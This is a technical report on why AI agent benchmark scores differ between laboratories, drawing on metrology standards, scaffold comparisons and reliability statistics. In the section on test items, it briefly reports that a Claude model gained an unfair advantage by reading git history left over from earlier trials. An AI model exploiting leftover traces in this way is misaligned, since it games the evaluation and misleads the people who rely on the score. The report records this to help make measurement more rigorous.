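# Interlaboratory reproducibility of AI agent capability scores

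## What an agent score contains and what agreement between laboratories means

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as executing commands or editing files, and choose its next action based on the results. Developers, government institutes, academic groups and leaderboard operators measure how capable agents are by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the share they complete. Any team that does this counts here as a laboratory. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark on the same model and still report different scores.

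Analytical chemistry has long had the same problem. Laboratories have compared their results for more than a century, according to Eurachem's *Let's call a PT scheme a PT scheme!* (2022), and they have standard ways of measuring how far results spread and of spotting a laboratory whose results are off. In AI, *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) has already argued that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and that researchers should report its precision, as other sciences do. Its worked example was a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, which is much simpler than an agent evaluation.

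### One task, from instruction to grade

In a hypothetical task, a small Python program calculates parking fees but charges for an extra hour when a car leaves exactly on the hour. The agent has to fix the error without changing how other programs call the fee function.

The run begins with the evaluation harness, the software that launches tasks, records what happens and calls the grader. It starts a sandbox, in this case a container with two processor cores, four gigabytes of memory, no network connection and a thirty-minute limit. It then copies the parking program into the sandbox and passes the instruction to the scaffold.

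The scaffold is the software that turns the model into an agent. It assembles a prompt from the instruction, standing directions ("run the tests before you finish") and a description of the available tools, such as one for shell commands and one for editing files. It sends this prompt to the model, which on its own can only return text. Here the text includes a request to list the files. The scaffold detects the request, runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. A dozen turns later, the model has found a line that rounds up when it should not, changed it and run the program's own tests. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold has to drop or shorten part of it. The loop ends when the model returns a message that the work is finished or when the scaffold reaches a limit, such as fifty turns.

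The grader then runs twelve tests that the agent never saw. Two of them failed before the fix and ten passed, and the attempt succeeds only if all twelve pass now. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software faults, uses the same rule, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Under this rule, the model's closing message does not affect the score. In the guide's example, a booking agent announces that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Not every task allows such a check, and some laboratories use a second language model as the grader. That model can return different verdicts on the same work and needs calibration against human graders.

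One attempt at one task, with its full record, is a rollout.

Writers disagree about what to call these parts. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, mostly use "harness" for the prompts, memory and tool handling around the model, but also use "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary prompted by this confusion, uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. It acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. In this report, "scaffold" means the prompts, tools, action loop, context handling and stopping rules together. "Evaluation harness" means only the outer software that launches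 and records runs. A "system" is a particular model in a particular scaffold.

### From rollouts to a success rate

An agent that fixes the parking program on one run may fail on the next, because model outputs vary. Laboratories therefore run several rollouts per task. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks with five rollouts each, and the agent passes 5, 3, 0 and 4 times. The success rates are 100%, 60%, 0% and 80%. Their mean, 60%, is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent can be expected to complete on a first try.

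Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises as k grows. Anthropic also describes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. If the parking task has a 60% success rate and the rollouts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its pass^3 is 0.6³, or about 22%. Two laboratories with identical records could therefore publish 94% and 22%, so readers can't compare scores without knowing which statistic each laboratory used. Below, "score" means pass@1 unless the text gives another statistic.

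### Repeatability, reproducibility and what lies between them

The vocabulary for agreement comes from metrology, the science of measurement. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), cited as ISO 5725, defines precision as the "closeness of agreement between independent test results obtained under stipulated conditions", so a method's precision depends on which conditions are stipulated.

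Repeatability is precision when one laboratory tests identical items by the same method, with the same operator and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, apply the same method to identical items. Both are usually expressed as standard deviations, written s_r and s_R when a study estimates them, so a larger number means worse agreement. ISO treats repeatability as the smallest spread a method can show and reproducibility as the largest. Machine-learning researchers often use "reproducibility" to mean the ability to rerun published code and get the published result.

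Intermediate precision lies between repeatability and reproducibility. It describes the spread of results when a single laboratory repeats a test with a different operator, instrument, calibration or reagent batch, or on a different day. ISO reports in Part 3 of the standard that in chemical analysis the standard deviation under such conditions may be two or three times that under repeatability conditions. When 35 laboratories determined the copper content of ore, measuring at different times alone made the standard deviation 1.5 times larger. A laboratory that repeats a test on a single afternoon is therefore likely to underestimate even the spread of its own results.

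The right-hand column below is a proposed translation to agents and forms no part of the standard.

| Condition | In ISO 5725 | For an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | One laboratory; same method, operator and equipment; short interval | One team reruns the same tasks on the same system, with the same machines, model access and grader, within a day or so |
| Intermediate precision | One laboratory; a changed operator, instrument, calibration or date | One team, but with another engineer, other machines or a later week |
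| Reproducibility | Different laboratories, operators and equipment; same method, identical items | Different teams with their own staff and machines, following one written protocol on the same system |

Precise results can still be wrong. ISO uses a separate term, trueness, for how close the average of many results comes to a true or accepted value. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed. Five laboratories using the original grader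 and scaffold might well have agreed closely on a figure near 42%.

### Ring trials and proficiency tests

A ring trial evaluates a method by having several laboratories test the same item with the same written procedure. The organiser then estimates s_r and s_R from their results. ISO calls this a "collaborative study" and requires the method to be standardized before the study begins.

*Conformity assessment* (2023), the ISO/IEC standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, defines a proficiency test as an evaluation of participating laboratories against criteria set beforehand, through a comparison between laboratories. Participants normally use the same method they use for paying customers. The organiser compares each result with an assigned value, which may come from a reference laboratory, how the organiser prepared the item, or a consensus of experts or participants.

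"Ring trial" is an informal name that chemists' official terminology discourages. Horwitz's *Nomenclature of interlaboratory analytical studies* (1994) advised against both "ring trial" and "round robin", and the IUPAC Gold Book's entry for *proficiency testing scheme* advises against calling proficiency testing a "ring test" in formal documents. People still use "ring trial" because it is short. Here it always means a study of a method.

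A method study and a proficiency test are poor substitutes for each other. Eurachem's leaflet for laboratories choosing between them, *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024), explains that everyone in a method study follows the prescribed procedure, which may be new to them, so the results need not reflect a laboratory's everyday work. If the statistical model assumes that all laboratories are equally variable, the study gives no information about any one of them. It may also show that the method is inadequate. For agents, a method study would measure how far apart six teams' scores lie when all six follow one protocol on one system, while a proficiency test would check whether team C's score is close enough to the assigned value. ISO/IEC points out that proficiency testing needs valid methods and suitable items, which a new field may not have. Agent evaluation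 looks like such a field, which is a reason to study the methods first.

Taking part in a proficiency test is fairly routine for a chemistry or calibration laboratory. *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World*, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, describes the usual process. In a gas comparison, each laboratory receives its own cylinder of the same mixture. In a calibration comparison, a single object, such as a resistor or a flow meter, is sent from one laboratory to the next. Each laboratory takes the measurement with its normal procedure and instruments and submits the result. The organiser replaces names with codes, scores each laboratory's deviation, and sends everyone a report in which each laboratory can identify only itself.

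The organiser does much of the work out of the participants' sight. ISO/IEC requires the organiser to assess whether the items are similar enough and will stay stable throughout the round, to tell participants to treat the items like routine samples, and to plan against collusion. When a single object circulates among participants, a round can take years, and someone usually has to recheck the object along the way.

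### Why "nominally identical" is a weaker promise for agents

ISO describes a test item as a sample that can be presumed identical for the intended purpose. This is a reasonable presumption for a cylinder of gas, and the organiser checks it. Agent evaluation starts with an advantage because task files, unlike samples of copper ore, can be copied exactly.

But an agent, unlike a gas mixture, can use whatever a laboratory leaves in the sandbox. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of changes to the code) left over from earlier trials. Anthropic gives no figure for the effect, but a laboratory that wiped the history between trials would presumably have reported a lower score than one that did not, and both could have believed they were running the same test. In the parking task, an open network connection might let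 the agent download a corrected copy of the program.

Agents also find solutions that a test's designers did not foresee. On a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, the customer got a better result, but the grader recorded a failure. A laboratory whose staff read the failed rollouts could defensibly score it as a success.

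When rollouts share a machine, several can fail because it runs short of memory. Those failures have a common cause, so they are not the independent results that ISO's definitions assume.

The method can also vary because part of it is often unwritten. Zhu and colleagues argue that the software and environment around the model are neither standardized across benchmarks nor reported in detail within any one of them. Even small choices can matter. If a model requests a tool in JSON, a structured text format, and adds a stray comma, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues. When a conversation gets too long, one scaffold deletes the oldest messages and another summarises them. The paper also compares two scaffolds whose standing prompts are about 200 and about 2,000 words long. Access to the model can differ too, since a prompt that runs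 through one provider's interface may trigger a content filter at another's. Their position paper uses these examples to explain how scores could diverge, but it doesn't measure how far they do.

Other gaps are in the tasks themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, identified the risk that a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one particular place. METR, an independent evaluator, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. A laboratory that corrects such a task without reporting the change has altered the test, even though the test's published description may stay the same.

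Welty and colleagues held that any change to a measurement procedure creates a new instrument. By that standard, two laboratories with different parsers have used different methods. The gap between their scores combines the ordinary spread between laboratories with a difference in method that neither recorded, so it is not reproducibility in ISO's sense.

### Who relies on agreement

Leaderboard readers treat a three-point lead as a difference between two models, often without knowing that the two scores may come from different teams using different scaffolds.

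Buyers rely on agreement between laboratories when they choose a model from published scores or check those scores against their own tests. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests allowed only one attempt at each coding problem and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo later built an agent evaluation that helped it judge the model more clearly. Anthropic sells the model, so its account deserves some caution, but it is plausible that a buyer's test and a developer's test can disagree because they measure different things.

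Disagreement between laboratories matters most when someone compares a score with a limit. VSL gives the example of industrial emissions, where differing analyses of the same gas affect compliance with limit values and, ultimately, environmental permits. A developer or public body that ties stronger safeguards to a capability score faces the same problem. If the safeguards apply from 50%, and one laboratory reports 46% and another 54%, the decision depends on which laboratory reports first, unless someone knows how much competent laboratories' results usually differ on this test. ISO's general guidance on measurement is that a result does not establish a real deviation from a specified value when the difference between them is within the range of unavoidable random error.

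## Deciding whether the score describes the model or the whole system

If one laboratory reports 46% and another 54%, they disagree only if both meant to measure the same quantity. Metrologists call that quantity the measurand, and laboratories rarely specify it when they publish agent scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that people use the same score in three incompatible ways. They treat it as a property of the model when they compare papers, as a property of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. According to the paper, only the last of these is well defined.

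### Three possible measurands

The system success rate is the share of tasks that one model completes in one scaffold. A buyer about to deploy that pairing needs this number.

Average ability is a model's success rate averaged over a range of scaffolds. It is the appropriate measure for claims that one model is better than another whatever software surrounds it, but it is undefined until someone specifies which scaffolds to include.

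Peak ability is the highest success rate the model can reach with the best scaffold available. It matters most to someone asking what a determined user could do with the model.

These can give very different answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in the same four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. Two of the models produced these results on 45 tasks from SWE-bench:

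| Measurand | MiniMax M3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in Codex CLI | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Success rate in OpenCode | 62.8% | 32.2% |
| Average over all four scaffolds | 44.2% | 33.8% |
| Best of the four scaffolds | 62.8% | 36.1% |

DeepSeek leads by about 5 points in Codex CLI, while MiniMax leads by 10 points on average and by 27 at its best. With only 45 tasks, DeepSeek's small lead could be due to chance, but MiniMax's 31-point lead in OpenCode is much harder to explain by chance.

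Suppose one laboratory tests MiniMax in OpenCode and reports 63%, while another tests it in Codex CLI and reports 31%. If the measurand is the system success rate, both can be right, because they tested different systems. The 32-point gap is then a real difference that a buyer can use to choose the better pairing. If the measurand is average ability, the same gap is error. One result is 19 points above the four-scaffold average and the other is 14 below it, only because each laboratory happened to use one scaffold out of many. If the measurand is peak ability, 63% is the best result so far and 31% falls 32 points short of it, since a poor scaffold can only lower an estimate of peak ability.

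Chance can still push that estimate up. If four scaffolds each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the highest of their four scores will average about 55%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

The measurand also has to specify the tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST, in its report AI 800-3, treats accuracy on a benchmark's own tasks and accuracy on the wider population of similar tasks as separate quantities. When two laboratories run the same 50 tasks, task selection cannot explain a difference between their scores, but it becomes a source of error when someone uses either score to predict performance on other tasks.

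Some researchers doubt that the model is worth isolating at all. In *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a coding agent in practice combines models, scaffolds, context and feedback, and that benchmarks should score the whole combination. They all work at the software company Tessl and have built such a system, so they make the other components themselves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this description of deployed agents but reply that anyone who compares models has to isolate the model's contribution. That seems right for claims about models. The reply is weaker when a developer has trained a model inside its own scaffold, because an average over other people's scaffolds may then not describe any system that people would use.

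### Choosing which scaffolds to run

Running every model in one standard scaffold requires the fewest runs, with only one set per model, and ensures that a difference in score can't come from a difference in scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collates benchmarks, considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. However, the resulting ranking strictly applies only to that scaffold.

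The main objection to standardising on one scaffold is under-elicitation, meaning that the test fails to draw out what the model can do. Gorinova and colleagues list nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The model scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, the scaffold supplied by the benchmark's own team, and 79.8% in ForgeCode, another company's scaffold. A laboratory that standardised on Terminus 2 would have reported a score about 17 points below one already achieved, although part of that difference may come from tuning ForgeCode to this benchmark.

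A standard scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing too much of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of scaffold help on a task that involves collecting and cleaning records while faults occur. When the scaffold performed every critical step, the average score was highest and the models tied. When the model did everything, differences appeared, but the weakest models' scores mixed bad decisions about faults with trouble doing mechanical work, such as writing out the cleaned records. An intermediate scaffold separated these two kinds of failure. A standard scaffold is therefore not neutral, and someone has to decide how much help it should give.

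Running each model in its developer's own scaffold is closer to how customers use it. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capability. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Just a Wrapper?* that such products might do best because a developer can train its model inside its own scaffold and then adjust the scaffold to suit the model. They call this speculation, though Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard.

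A developer's own scaffold may not bring out a model's peak ability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to compare Claude Code and Codex with METR's default scaffolds. It measured time horizon, which is roughly the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. Neither product appeared to do better than the defaults. In the Terminal-Bench list, Claude Code came last of the nine scaffolds, at 58.0%.

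The other objection, raised by Epoch AI, is that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing" on the evaluation, which means adjusting the scaffold until the score rises without any matching gain on other work. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility about scaffolds built for one benchmark. Customising also makes models harder to compare, because the scaffold changes along with the model.

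Researchers need several scaffolds to estimate average ability or to test whether a ranking holds when the scaffold changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a minimum of two models in two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, grader and stopping rules held constant. Their experiment used three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, with two runs of each. They compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of a single successful attempt out of 200, so the experiment shows only that these models scored so closely that their ranking depended on the scaffold.

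Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking of a larger set of models on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, changed substantially with the scaffold. A pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Testing a model in several scaffolds is expensive. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, each additional scaffold required 2,956 more attempts per model across six benchmarks. It can also be unclear which scaffolds belong in the average. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 averaged 70.4 points in OpenCode and 58.7 in DeepAgents but about 12 in both Pi CLI and Codex CLI. Its average over the four is 38, which is at least 20 points from its score in any one of them. Evaluators who think a capable model should cope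 with unfamiliar software will want to include the two low scores, while those who blame the software will want to leave them out. No calculation can settle this disagreement, so the evaluator has to choose the scaffolds before seeing the scores.

Gundlach and colleagues' advice depends on what is being measured. To learn how a model will perform in typical use, they recommend fixing the scaffold that people will deploy. To learn its maximum performance, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. For a first comparison between laboratories, the system success rate looks like the most practical choice, because every laboratory can receive the same scaffold without having to agree on a representative set.

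### How reliably leaderboards rank systems and models

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how much a score depends on conditions that could reasonably have been different. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the method to language models that rate learners' writing, explains the decisions it requires. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart, and then lists the facets, which are the conditions over which the result should hold, such as prompt wording or the choice of rater. The method treats variation between the objects as signal and variation that would change their order under other acceptable conditions as error.

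In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this method to agents. Their main data were 29,923 rollouts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is public and runs models in more than one scaffold. The data cover nine benchmarks, 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with the same model at two reasoning settings counted as two models. Each rollout was recorded as a pass or a fail. Many combinations are missing, and only nine models appear on every benchmark.

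For each benchmark, the researchers modelled the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so contributions from different sources can be added together. The contributions were:

- the task, since some are harder for everyone;
- the model;
- the scaffold;
- model by task, where a model is unusually good or bad at a particular task;
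- scaffold by task;
- model by scaffold, where a pairing does better or worse than its two parts would suggest.

The analysis estimates how much each contribution varies. The logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. This residual includes chance differences between rollouts and any effect specific to one model in one scaffold on one task. The data cannot separate the two because the leaderboard has few repeated runs of the same combination.

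Let M be the variance between models, S between scaffolds and R the residual, with MS, MT and ST for the combinations of model, scaffold and task. If every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is:

M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + R/(s × t))

A value of 1 means that the ranking would be the same under any tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and 0 means that the ranking contains no lasting information about the models. The formula includes MS but not S because a scaffold changes the models' order only if it helps some models more than others.

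For a ranking of systems, the reliability is:

(M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + R)/t)

When the score describes the whole system, MS counts as signal rather than error, because a good match between model and scaffold is a real advantage of the system. The same match would distort a ranking of models.

In a hypothetical example, the variances are 1 for M, 0.8 for MS, 1 for MT and 3.29 for R. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the error terms are 0.8/2, 1/50 and 3.29/100, which add up to 0.453, so reliability is 1/1.453, or 0.69. Unlimited tasks would remove the last two terms but raise reliability only to 1/1.4, or 0.71. Using six scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.86.

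The six-scaffold design takes three times as many rollouts, but the improvement comes from the added scaffolds rather than the added rollouts. If the laboratory used those 300 rollouts per model on 150 tasks in two scaffolds, reliability would be only 0.71. Running 17 tasks in six scaffolds, which takes about as many rollouts as the original design, would give 0.82. If S is 0.5 and ST is 1, the original 50 tasks rank *systems* with a reliability of 0.96, so the same records would support much stronger conclusions about systems than about models.

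Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The reliabilities below are medians of the estimated ranges.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Pairings tested | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
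| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The reliability of the rankings is 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, which is the gain on τ-bench Airline. The gain would be almost nothing on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

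The study also defines inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals are wide, and the Online-Mind2Web data are compatible with anything from no agreement to fairly good agreement.

Gundlach and colleagues used the same leaderboard but reached a seemingly opposite result for CORE-Bench Hard. They found that rankings under two of its scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code, were negatively correlated. The results probably differ because the Claude Code scores come from Claude models, so the correlation rests on a few closely related models, while Hardy and colleagues used all 34 models and three scaffolds. Both analyses found that SciCode rankings are largely consistent across scaffolds.

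The wide intervals are unsurprising because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. On USACO, 13 models produced 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and estimates of how models and scaffolds interact there depend almost entirely on that model and the statistical assumptions. Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions about how large each variance might be. When they fitted an ordinary logistic model instead, they found no lasting difference between models on either USACO or AssistantBench. Systems and models still differ under this method, since the ordinary estimates for AssistantBench imply a reliability of about 0.82 for systems. The exact figures for models are much less trustworthy than this contrast.

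They also seem to describe rankings made in one scaffold at a time, since the published values nearly match the inter-scaffold reliabilities, as the formulas predict when s is 1. If so, averaging over both scaffolds would raise the figure for SWE-bench Verified Mini from 0.543 to about 0.70. A low figure can also mean that the models are close in ability, which changing the scaffolds won't fix. Hardy and colleagues stress that their results apply to the current set of leading models and would need to be recalculated for a different set.

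If the claim is about agentic work in general, spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks improves reliability. The researchers fitted a joint model to all nine benchmarks and projected that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Reaching about 0.71 would take about 14 tasks per benchmark and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. A smaller analysis of the Harbor Index, a collection of tasks from many agent benchmarks, showed the same pattern. But adding benchmarks again changes the measurand, so a laboratory that wants to know how well a model repairs software gains little from a more reliable ranking across web browsing, science and customer service.

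These figures all concern rankings, but a safety threshold depends on the score itself. A scaffold that adds ten points to every score leaves the models' order unchanged but can push several of them above a 50% limit. The formula for the reliability of a model's absolute score therefore adds S, ST and the variance in task difficulty to the error. In the invented example, with a task variance of 4, two scaffolds and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.56 instead of 0.69. In the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability was lower on every benchmark and close to zero on several. They concluded that these benchmarks could not support a reliable absolute score for a model.

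A threshold can avoid most of this error if it specifies one scaffold and a fixed list of tasks. The remaining error comes from chance variation between rollouts and from differences between laboratories. The leaderboard data cannot be used to estimate the error from differences between laboratories because they do not include results from separate laboratories.

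## How much scores change when only the scaffold changes

Researchers have compared scores on several benchmarks using the same model and tasks but different scaffolds. The differences range from less than one percentage point to 48 points, so anyone planning a comparison needs to know which of them come from setups like their own.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied the data for Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates, is a large public source of such comparisons. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard's first 21,730 rollouts, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks, used a single evaluation harness, and cost about $40,000. The team found that only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

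Three of the benchmarks have results for many models in two scaffolds. For SWE-bench Verified Mini and CORE-Bench Hard, the team compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with its own "generalist" scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. For Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, it compared the web agents SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which controls the browser through an automation library.

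| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Models compared | Median gap | Largest gap | Rough chance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | SWE-Agent, generalist | 12 | 27 points | 48 points | 19 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | CORE-Agent, generalist | 12 | 9 points | 16 points | 18 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct | 10 | 9.5 points | 14 points | 8 points |

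The table again counts a model at two reasoning settings as two models, and the medians are of the size of the score differences, regardless of which scaffold scored higher. The scores of two equally good scaffolds would differ by no more than the chance margin about 95% of the time if each scaffold attempted every task once and the runs were independent. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller because both scaffolds attempt the same tasks.

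The 48-point gap comes from o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored 2% in the generalist scaffold and 50% in SWE-Agent at its high reasoning setting. At its low setting it scored 6% and 54%. Chance can't explain gaps of this size, but they are a poor guide to how much the scores of two competent laboratories would differ. In the generalist scaffold, all five OpenAI entries scored 12% or less, while the four Claude entries scored between 24% and 46%. In SWE-Agent, the same nine entries all scored between 44% and 54%. The OpenAI models could evidently repair software, so something about the generalist scaffold probably hindered them. The problem did not affect every kind of task, since on CORE-Bench Hard o4-mini at high reasoning scored 36% in the generalist scaffold and 27% in CORE-Agent.

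The CORE-Bench evidence is much weaker. Every gap is within the chance margin. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, and 12 fair coin tosses would give 9 or more heads about 7% of the time. Faults in the benchmark's grading add to the doubt. On Online Mind2Web, half of the gaps are 10 points or more, and they are harder to dismiss as chance because the benchmark has 300 tasks.

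The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons on SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work per task. However, SWE-Agent's published costs are too high because they exclude discounts for reusing stored prompts.

### Gaps on SWE-bench and τ-bench

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so both gaps are well beyond chance. But they are the largest gaps observed, and the article doesn't name the scaffolds or give the number of runs.

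On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues. They took both numbers from a March 2026 leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, so the 9.5-point gap is second-hand. Because six leading models differ by only 4.9 points in SEAL, they conclude that the scaffold matters about twice as much as the model. This comparison is uneven, because six models at the top of a leaderboard are bound to score close together, whereas nobody chose Claude Code and SEAL for their similarity.

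Their own experiment was better controlled. It ran three models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, with the same containers, grader and 50-step limit throughout. GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher in the fullest scaffold than in the simplest, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 8.5 points higher. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers had picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and had made the simplest scaffold deliberately bare, and both choices raise that ratio.

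*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a September 2026 test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, the forerunner of τ2-bench. Each model attempted 15 tasks once in each scaffold. The largest difference between scaffolds in one model's average reward was 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. A sample this small can establish little, because four equally good scaffolds, each with an even chance of success on every task, would typically differ by about 0.27 between best and worst through luck alone. The paper reports that none of its tests reached statistical significance and presents the figures only as estimates.

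### Terminal-Bench and the time limit

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, repaired 28 and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then ran OpenAI models in both Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus 2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points lower. In an earlier abstract of the study, under the same title, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré give the largest drop as 29.9 points.

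Time limits for Terminal-Bench tasks range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap for GPT-5.4 closed and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to about 5 points. They conclude that Codex is mostly faster rather than more capable. In the audit, more than half of all failed attempts at the normal limits ran out of time, which supports this explanation. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, although different models ran in each.

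The experiment shows that a 20-point "scaffold effect" can depend almost entirely on the time limit. Two laboratories that give agents different amounts of time could therefore report very different gaps between the same two scaffolds. The 20 points matter to someone who needs an answer within 15 minutes, but not to someone asking what GPT-5.4 can do given enough time. The experiment doesn't show why Terminus 2 is slower. Extra time also brings both scaffolds closer to the highest score the models can reach on these tasks, which would narrow the gap whatever its cause.

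The newest results show smaller gaps. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, six models ran in both their developer's scaffold and Terminus 2 during May and June 2026, with five attempts per task.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Developer's scaffold minus Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
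| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

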